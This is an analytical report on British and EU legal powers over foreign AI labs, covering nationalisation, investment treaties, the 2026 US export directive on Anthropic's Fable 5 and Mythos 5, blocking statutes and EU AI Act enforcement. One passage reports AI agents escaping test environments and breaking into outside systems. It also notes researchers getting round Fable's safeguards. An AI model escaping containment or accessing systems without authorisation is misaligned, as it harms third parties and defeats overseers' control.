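In principle, Parliament can take any property in Britain by passing an act. The Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* explains that the main restraint is the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property of companies as well as people. A taking should serve the public interest and be proportionate, which usually means paying compensation. British courts can review the regulations that ministers make under the act, but they cannot strike down the act itself for breaching the Convention. They can declare it incompatible, and the owner can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

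Compensation does not have to match what the owner spent. In July 2026 the minister said an independent valuer would decide what Jingye should receive, and that the amount "could be nil". Jingye had invested £1.2 billion since the purchase, according to China's Commerce Ministry, but British Steel lost £205 million in 2023 and had liabilities of £1.04 billion against assets of £788 million (Caixin Global, 2026). In a statement carried by AAP, Jingye said the government had already refused reasonable compensation because it considered British Steel to have "no value". *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reported that on 25 August Jingye was still demanding payment for all its losses. By early September, the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* (2026) listed two sets of regulations,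 both about the transfer and neither about compensation.

Britain has nationalised a company without compensating its shareholders. After the government nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support. The valuer awarded nothing, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the former shareholders' complaint. An act nationalising the example branch could require its valuer to assume that the parent had withdrawn its contracts, models and compute, which might leave a business worth very little. The parent would object that the state had rescued Northern Rock but was now destroying a healthy business, and a court might well find that distinction important.

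### Which treaties would protect an American owner

Investment treaties allow foreign owners to seek compensation through an international tribunal instead of the host country's courts. Jingye can use the 1986 treaty between Britain and China. Philipp Kurek, an arbitration lawyer and partner at Haynes Boone, says the treaty permits nationalisation for a public purpose if the government pays the investment's real value (Haynes Boone, 2026). An investor can go to arbitration over the amount after six months of trying to settle. Jingye had started consultations by June 2026, so a case could begin around the end of the year. Peter Ware of the law firm Browne Jacobson expects the large sums Britain has spent on British Steel to limit what Jingye can recover, though he does not rule out a treaty claim.

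An American parent has no such treaty to use, because Britain and the United States have never agreed a bilateral investment treaty and the United States does not belong to the CPTPP, the Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in December 2024. Some American groups may have indirect protection if they own their British subsidiary through a company in a place that has an investment treaty with Britain, such as Singapore or Hong Kong. The CPTPP lets governments refuse its benefits to shell companies controlled from outside the member countries, but some older treaties have no such rule.

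The parent would have to set up that ownership before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then sued under the treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights. If a lab reorganised after British ministers began discussing a takeover, a tribunal would probably dismiss its claim for the same reason.

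Without a treaty, the parent could sue in the English courts, apply to the European Court of Human Rights, or ask the American government to take up its claim. Under the *Barcelona Traction* judgment, the United States could not normally bring a claim if Britain took the subsidiary's property, because the direct victim would be a British company. It would have a stronger case if Britain took shares that the American parent held directly, because the parent would have lost its own property. This would give British ministers a reason to take the property rather than the shares. DeepMind Technologies' single share belongs to a British holding company, so an American claim would be difficult either way.

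### What the state would get from the example branch

Suppose Parliament passed an act to nationalise the example branch, and officers arrived at the London office on the morning it took effect.

| Item | What the state would hold | What the parent could do within hours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contracts | 300 contracts with employees who can resign | Offer them other jobs and stop awarding them its shares |
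| Laptops | The machines | Lock or erase any that connect to the internet |
| Local code | Partial copies, if officers could decrypt them | Close the main store in America |
| Patents | Any in the subsidiary's name | Very little, but it would keep those in its own name |
| Cloud accounts | Nothing usable | Close all of them |
| Weights | Nothing | End the remote connection |

The researchers would be the most valuable part of the subsidiary. If the state took the subsidiary's shares, the researchers' contracts would continue unchanged, because the same company would still employ them. But an English court cannot order an employee to work. Some researchers might stay out of conviction or because they had families in London, and those without the right to work in America could wait months for a visa. The state could also enforce any clause that temporarily barred them from joining a competitor,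 though this would only keep them idle.

The government could afford to pay the researchers. At an assumed £300,000 each, 300 researchers would cost £90 million a year, much less than the government spent on British Steel between April 2025 and May 2026. However, the government would have no frontier model for them to work on and would need to find compute. It would have a very good research team, but the researchers would be free to leave.

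Officers could keep the laptops offline to stop the parent from erasing them. The disks would probably be encrypted, with the recovery keys on the parent's systems, so the officers would need the employees' passwords. The code might then reveal a lot about the parent's methods, but training a comparable model would also require the training data, the software that manages the data centre, and the data centre itself.

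A British patent protects an invention only in Britain. The Patents Act 1977 already allows the government to use a patented invention for public services without the owner's consent, in return for compensation, so it would not need to nationalise the company to do this. American patents are governed by American law. British legislation has long recognised this kind of limit. The *British Steel Act 1988*, which prepared an earlier British Steel for privatisation, made separate provision for property whose ownership depended on foreign law. By taking the subsidiary's shares, the state could indirectly own an American patent registered in the subsidiary's name, but the parent has probably kept the important ones.

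Parliament could also declare that the weights in America now belonged to the British state, but the parent could ignore it. After its 1958 revolution, Iraq similarly confiscated the property of the late King Faisal II, including shares and a bank balance in New York. In 1965, an American appeals court refused to enforce the confiscation because the property was in the United States when Iraq tried to take it. The same rule would protect the parent's servers in America.

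The state might instead order the parent to keep the accounts open. The minister responsible for the 2026 steel bill told the Commons that its structure closely followed the Banking Act 2009, and the bill included "continuity obligations". In the Banking Act, these require companies in a failed bank's old group to keep providing the services the transferred business needs, in return for reasonable payment. A similar clause in an AI act would at least make it unlawful for the parent to cut London off. But British ministers would be asking a company whose subsidiary they had just taken to give the state's new employees access to its most valuable secrets. The parent would almost certainly refuse and fight the penalties.

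It would also be difficult to keep a takeover secret while Parliament legislated. The 2025 steel Act took a day to pass, and the nationalisation bill took two months. Even a day would give the parent time to close accounts, erase laptops and tell its staff to stay at home. Ministers have one faster power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations, including ones that requisition or confiscate property, before Parliament votes. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and in any case after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers can use this power only in an emergency, such as a threat of serious damage to human welfare, that existing law cannot deal with adequately. A model that was shutting down hospitals would probably qualify, but a lab's refusal to share its test results would not.

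### Whether Britain could take over DeepMind

A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, pointed out that DeepMind and Arm are still UK-registered companies and concluded that Britain had "a few nuclear options to take them over". This is right under British law. Parliament could nationalise DeepMind Technologies Limited by transferring one share, even though Google is headquartered in the United States.

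DeepMind Technologies is registered in Britain, but that matters much less than what it owns, which is mostly a tax refund and money due from other Alphabet companies. The state would gain nothing from the refund because it is the one that owes it. A British court could make the British companies pay what they owe, but any American ones could refuse, and the state would then have to sue them in California. DeepMind Technologies also sells its research to the rest of Alphabet, which would have no reason to keep buying it after nationalisation.

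Nationalising DeepMind Technologies would not transfer the researchers to the state, because other Alphabet companies employ them. To include them, the act would also have to name those employers and transfer the researchers' contracts, and anyone who objected could leave. Patents filed in DeepMind Technologies' name might have some value if the company still owned them. Google would keep control of the Gemini weights and the means of running them, apart from any copies in UK data centres.

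Arm would be a more rewarding target. It earns its money by licensing chip designs, has thousands of staff in Britain and, like Nexperia, heads its own group, so a British government that seized it would get a working business. The government would also face the problem the Dutch had with Dongguan, because Arm's foreign offices, customers and engineers could refuse to deal with the new owner.

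## When the home government gives contrary orders

Britain and the United States both have authority over an American lab's London office, Britain because the office is there and the United States because the office is American-owned and uses American technology. If their orders conflict, the company has to break one country's law or find a way to satisfy both. European governments prevailed in such conflicts in 1965 and 1982. In June 2026, however, when the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models, Britain could only ask for an exemption.

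### How American law reaches a London office

The US government can order an American company to control what its subsidiaries do, and the company can usually comply because it chooses their directors. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran also apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

American export law still applies to technology after it leaves the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a London company to get an American licence before it sends a controlled American design to Singapore, even if no American takes part. Lawyers call such a transfer a re-export.

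Under the same regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but a company formed abroad does, so the example branch is a foreign person even though an American company owns all of it.

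| What happens to controlled American technology | How the regulations classify it |
|---|---|
| The parent sends it to the London office | Export to the United Kingdom |
| A British researcher reads it while visiting California | Deemed export to the United Kingdom |
| The London office shows it to a French colleague at the next desk | Deemed re-export to France, with exceptions for some employees |
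| The London office sends it to a laboratory in Singapore | Re-export to Singapore |

Few civilian technologies need an American licence for export to Britain, so researchers in London can normally work with American colleagues without thinking about these rules. But BIS can quickly impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

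### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cyber security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

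Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered any location outside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence even for an American citizen working in London. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the directive covered its own foreign employees, including those in the United States.

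The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the regulations) that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

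The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes wording that expressly included deemed exports and re-exports.

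| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Selected organisations | The public, worldwide |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Approved American organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved American organisations, while Anthropic sought permission for others | The public, worldwide |

The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively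 and cooperate with the government.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

No court has ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a federal judge, Rita Lin, had ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon, but that case was about the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, not export law.

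Some objections concern the two grounds themselves. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality, including British and Canadian. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology.

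The more important objection for a foreign office is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but doesn't receive the weights or the code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its rules, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

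The government could argue that access to a model may give away more than it seems to, because users can copy much of what the model can do by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that a model's dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology if someone needed them to build a cyber weapon. But the letter required a licence for the models and did not identify any such answers.

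These objections are much weaker for a lab's own researchers. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review accept that the weights are probably technology in the legal sense, and a foreign employee who works with them directly probably receives a controlled release if the weights are on the control list or a letter covers them. At the example branch, a researcher who only sends prompts to a new model could make the same argument as an ordinary customer, but one who can open the weights, change the training code or copy parts of either could not. The American claim over an employee's work therefore gets stronger as that work gets closer to frontier research.

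### Foreign staff and AISI

The licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. The company's statements describe how it shut out customers but not what its London researchers could still use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the controls could also extend to contractors and affiliates, and to internal tools or AI agents that pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A London researcher who never used Fable directly might therefore have lost access to a coding assistant that ran on it.

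The directive could also have worked against its purpose. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Since Anthropic's London researchers reportedly work on safety, a nationality rule would be especially disruptive to that work.

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say whether AISI could still use them after the directive, which covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Downing Street spent that first weekend asking the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic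 had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### American testing before release

Ten days before the directive, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to avoid licensing. It invites developers of certain advanced models to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, mainly to check for dangerous cyber capabilities. Chatham House says an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order expressly creates no duty to get a licence or approval, and it left agencies to work out which models it covers and how to measure them.

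HSF Kramer questions how voluntary this is when the government could send an export-control letter to a company that stays out, or to one that takes part and then disagrees with officials. Anthropic had worked with the government before launching Fable and still received one. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work alongside government testers, and to provide compute for their research.

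By September, the American government also wanted to see new models before its allies did. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was reportedly the first time a lab had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had still allowed British testing, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier.

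The White House reversed its ban on 11 October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The interruption was closer to six weeks for Mythos 5.1. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the labs whose unreleased models AISI could test again, which suggests that Google's non-binding promise of "priority technical access" had offered little protection.

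The American government now uses voluntary testing and requests about who may see a model and when, and it keeps a licence requirement in reserve. A request is harder for another government to oppose than a formal order because the company is legally free to refuse. Britain could complain to the White House in September, but it had no American legal measure to challenge.

### Fruehauf-France

In late 1964 the French truck maker Berliet ordered 60 trailers from Fruehauf-France and planned to resell them to China. Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned about two thirds of Fruehauf-France. American law prohibited trade with China, and in January 1965 the US Treasury told the parent company to stop the sale. Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to cancel, but Berliet refused and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages.

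The American directors had a majority on the board and wanted to obey the Treasury. The French minority directors went to a local commercial court, which appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and fulfil the contract. In *Fruehauf v Massardy*, decided in May 1965, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment. The judges reasoned that cancelling the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work, and that a court had to consider the company's own interests as well as those of its majority shareholder.

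The Treasury then dropped the matter, because Fruehauf Corporation, the Detroit parent, no longer controlled its French subsidiary and could hardly be punished for what an administrator did. The administrator delivered the trailers without putting Fruehauf in breach of its own government's order.

Even if English courts had the same power, using it on an AI lab would achieve much less. The French administrator took over a factory that could build trailers without further help from Detroit. An administrator at the example branch would take over researchers whose model was in America. The parent's loss of control protected Fruehauf Corporation in the French case, but here it would give the American government a reason to cut off the branch's access to the model.

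### The Siberian pipeline

The dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline involved several governments and far more money. Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries, and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence, even for contracts signed before the ban.

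The European Community protested that this violated international law. Britain and France went further and ordered companies to perform their contracts:

- On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to comply with the American ban. One was John Brown Engineering, a Scottish company that built turbines to a General Electric design.
- On 23 August the French government used its powers of requisition to make Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, deliver the compressors it had built. Three left the port of Le Havre on a ship within days.

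The United States responded with denial orders, which barred the companies from receiving American goods and technology. It later narrowed the orders to oil and gas equipment, but they could still damage the companies. Dresser France lost access to engineering data on its parent's computers in Pittsburgh. France could order the company to ship finished compressors, but it could not restore access to the data.

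In a private lawsuit, a Dutch court reached the same result as the British and French ministers. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, had agreed to supply geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the American ban. On 17 September 1982 the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, with a penalty for each day of delay. He held that Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law, so the United States could not rely on nationality. He also held that shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union did not have the direct effects in America that might have justified the ban.

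Reagan lifted the ban and the denial orders on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied joining any such agreement. The ban had united America's closest allies against it and was costing American companies business, and much of the equipment was leaving Europe anyway. The British and French orders added to the pressure by removing any hope that European companies would quietly comply.

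The dispute was also an incomplete test of European independence. John Brown needed General Electric rotors for its turbines and could deliver only as many turbines as it had rotors. A licensed French manufacturer could make more rotors. Without that manufacturer, the orders to perform would have achieved less with each delivery, as the supply of rotors ran down.

### Blocking statutes

Lord Cockfield acted under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which is still in force. The Act is a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with certain foreign orders. When another country's measures for controlling international trade damage or threaten Britain's trading interests, a minister may prohibit people who do business in Britain from obeying those measures. Anyone who ignores the prohibition risks an unlimited fine.

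Three limits on the Act would matter in a dispute over AI. First, it covers foreign measures only so far as they apply to acts outside the foreign country, and an American company that switches off a server in Oregon is acting inside the United States. Second, it exempts foreign companies and most foreign individuals from prosecution for what they do outside Britain, so a prohibition would be much easier to enforce against the London subsidiary than against its parent. Third, it applies only to measures taken under a country's law, which probably excludes a request like the one the White House made in September 2026.

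The European Union has had its own blocking statute since 1996. It forbids European companies to comply with listed American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, unless the European Commission permits it. The American rules used against Anthropic are not on the list, though the Commission could propose adding them.

A German telecoms case shows how a blocking statute can apply to a service. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cut off telephone and internet service to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could annul the termination if the company had acted to comply with the sanctions, but that it also had to consider whether continuing the service would cause the company disproportionate losses. If the bank won, a German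 court could have the service restored because the network was in Germany, but it would have been less confident of enforcing such an order against an exchange in the United States.

### Ordering a branch to keep using a model in America

Suppose the American government sends the parent of the example branch a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the parent cuts off its London staff from a new model while they are halfway through testing it for dangerous capabilities. If the British government wanted the tests to continue, a minister with suitable legislation could order the subsidiary to finish them. The order would be valid in Britain, but the researchers would still have no access to the model.

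| | Fruehauf-France, 1965 | Dresser France, 1982 | Example branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host wants | Delivery of trailers | Delivery of compressors | Continued use of a model |
| Where it is | A French factory | A French factory and port | American servers |
| Who has to act | Staff in France | Staff in France | The parent, in America |
| What the home government can do | Punish the parent | Punish the parent and stop future supplies | Have the parent end access at once |

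A finished compressor can still be used after its maker loses access to American technology. A model served from abroad is more like the Pittsburgh database, since every prompt needs a new response from a machine in the other country. English courts do not usually order people to do the impossible, and they would have little reason to fine a subsidiary for losing a connection that only its parent could restore.

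The British government might instead order the parent to act, if the parent had agreed to accept British authority or did enough business in Britain. Obeying would require the parent to do something in the United States that its own government regarded as a crime, and a British judge could take the American criminal penalties into account. Even the *Sensor* judgment offers Britain little support, because it rejected an American claim over a Dutch company's conduct in the Netherlands, whereas here the United States would be regulating an American company's conduct in the United States.

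Britain would have a better chance if a copy of the weights were already in a British data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend that countries without frontier labs negotiate guarantees of access and keep control over inference, the running of a finished model. If the operator and its staff were in Britain too, a minister could order them to keep the model running, much as France ordered Dresser to ship its compressors. But the American government could refuse to let the weights leave, attach conditions to the licence, or withhold later versions. Without updates, the model would still be useful for checking a past test, but it would become less useful each month for studying the frontier.

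The branch could still obey some orders without American help, such as an order to preserve its local test records and let its researchers explain to AISI what they have already seen. The United States might regard some of those explanations as re-exports of controlled technology. If it did, Britain would have the same advantage as in 1982, because the researchers and records would be in London, though a researcher who later travelled to California might face legal action there. To use the 1980 Act against an American ban on such explanations, however, a minister would have to show that the ban threatened Britain's trading interests, a test Parliament did not write with safety in mind.

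## Safety rules that apply because a model is sold locally

A country can also regulate a foreign lab because the lab sells a model there. An American carmaker selling cars in Britain must fit brakes that meet British standards, whether or not it has a British factory. Such rules have a firmer legal basis than a claim of authority based only on effects within the country, because the seller supplies the product there.

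The same reasoning works for AI. A law can require anyone who supplies a model in the country to test it first, even if they built it elsewhere and have no local office. The duty then falls on the supplier, usually the parent company or a sales company it controls, and the government can threaten to stop sales without acting abroad. But because the duty depends on supply, a British law of this kind would not apply to a lab that researches a dangerous model in London and never supplies it to anyone in Britain.

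Britain has no law that sets safety rules for general-purpose models sold there. The European Union does. Because of Brexit, the EU law doesn't apply in Britain, but it binds American labs with London offices whenever they sell in the EU.

### What a seller must do under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. The chapter imposes duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. These duties apply whether or not the provider is based in the EU.

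A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The weights can stay outside the EU. If a customer in Lyon pays to send prompts to a model on a server in Texas, the provider has supplied the model in France.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that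 the model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it meets the threshold.

The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology improves, under the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024). It can also designate a model that used less compute. The criteria for designation include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules.

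The provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model, which includes having testers try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that come from the model's development.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack and theft.

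The last duty can apply to a data centre in Oregon, so the EU is regulating conduct in the United States. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Signatories agree to report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to run lighter tests while a model is still in development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells a model there, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 54* explains. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. It must resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. The representative can be a subsidiary in Dublin or an outside firm, and need not employ anyone who has worked on the model.

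### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate the model, and finally require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Alphabet, 3% would be about $12 billion. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information. Collecting a fine could be difficult if the company has few assets in Europe.

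A few days earlier, on 27 July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, but didn't change the four duties or the research exclusions. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include the main chatbots.

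For those systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff to explain them. They can also make a company's promises legally binding and fine it for breaking them, so the AI Office can obtain commitments similar to takeover undertakings without waiting for a takeover. The inspection powers could matter for Anthropic's offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, but they do not extend to London. Their purpose is to check compliance with the Act, so they do not bring research that the Act excludes under regulation.

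The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as representative for some providers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The enforcing unit had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

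The requests followed several accidents during testing. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google later disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cyber security test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

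In October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests to leading providers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It appears not to have imposed any penalties so far.

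Even a recall would have a limited effect on the danger that prompted these investigations. The provider would have to cut off customers in the EU, but it would keep the weights in America and could go on testing the model there.

### When research and in-house use fall outside the Act

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the summer's accidents, because it excludes research in three places. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a lab is still using for research, development or prototyping before release. It also exempts models developed and put into use solely for scientific research and development.

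The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but this exception probably does not help the Commission much, even when an agent attacks another company's servers. The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which poorly describes an accidental escape. The definition of a general-purpose model also has its own exclusion, with no exception for real-world tests.

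The Commission has a better argument if the accident reveals something about a model already on sale. A provider has to manage the risks of its released models, and weak containment or a tendency to break rules may carry over from one model to the next. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

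Internal use is harder to classify than testing. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accordingly treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU.

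The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read broadly, this removes the exception for internal use, so a frontier lab must follow the rules even for models it never releases. A narrower reading is that it covers only models already on the market, because the obligations fall on providers and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market.

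The narrow reading is closer to the articles, and EU courts do not let a recital override them. But the articles also give the broad reading some support. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and the recital treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. A coding assistant that a lab's staff use every day in Munich could meet that description, unlike a model that runs only for staff in California. Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they use it only in-house.

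| What the lab does with the model | Do the duties for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests it before release | No, though it may have to notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in the EU |
| Develops and uses it solely for scientific research | No |
| Uses it only in California and London, for work unrelated to its EU products or to people in the EU | No |
| Lets staff in an EU office use it for purely internal work | No for an ordinary model; disputed for one with systemic risk |
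| Uses it in-house to check EU customers' chats for misuse | Yes, because the service depends on it |
| Uses it in-house to sift job applications in Munich | Yes, because it affects people's rights |
| Supplies it to customers in the EU, even free of charge | Yes |

No court has ruled on the in-house cases, and the two rows on chats and job applications rely on the recital and the Commission's guidelines.

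The exemption for scientific research could matter most for a model that helps a lab build its next model. If the lab also plans to sell the model, the exemption does not apply, because the model was not developed solely for research. But a lab could train a model specifically to automate its own AI research and never offer it to anyone else. Because the Act does not define scientific research, the lab would have a reasonable argument that such a model is exempt, even if it were more capable than any model on sale.

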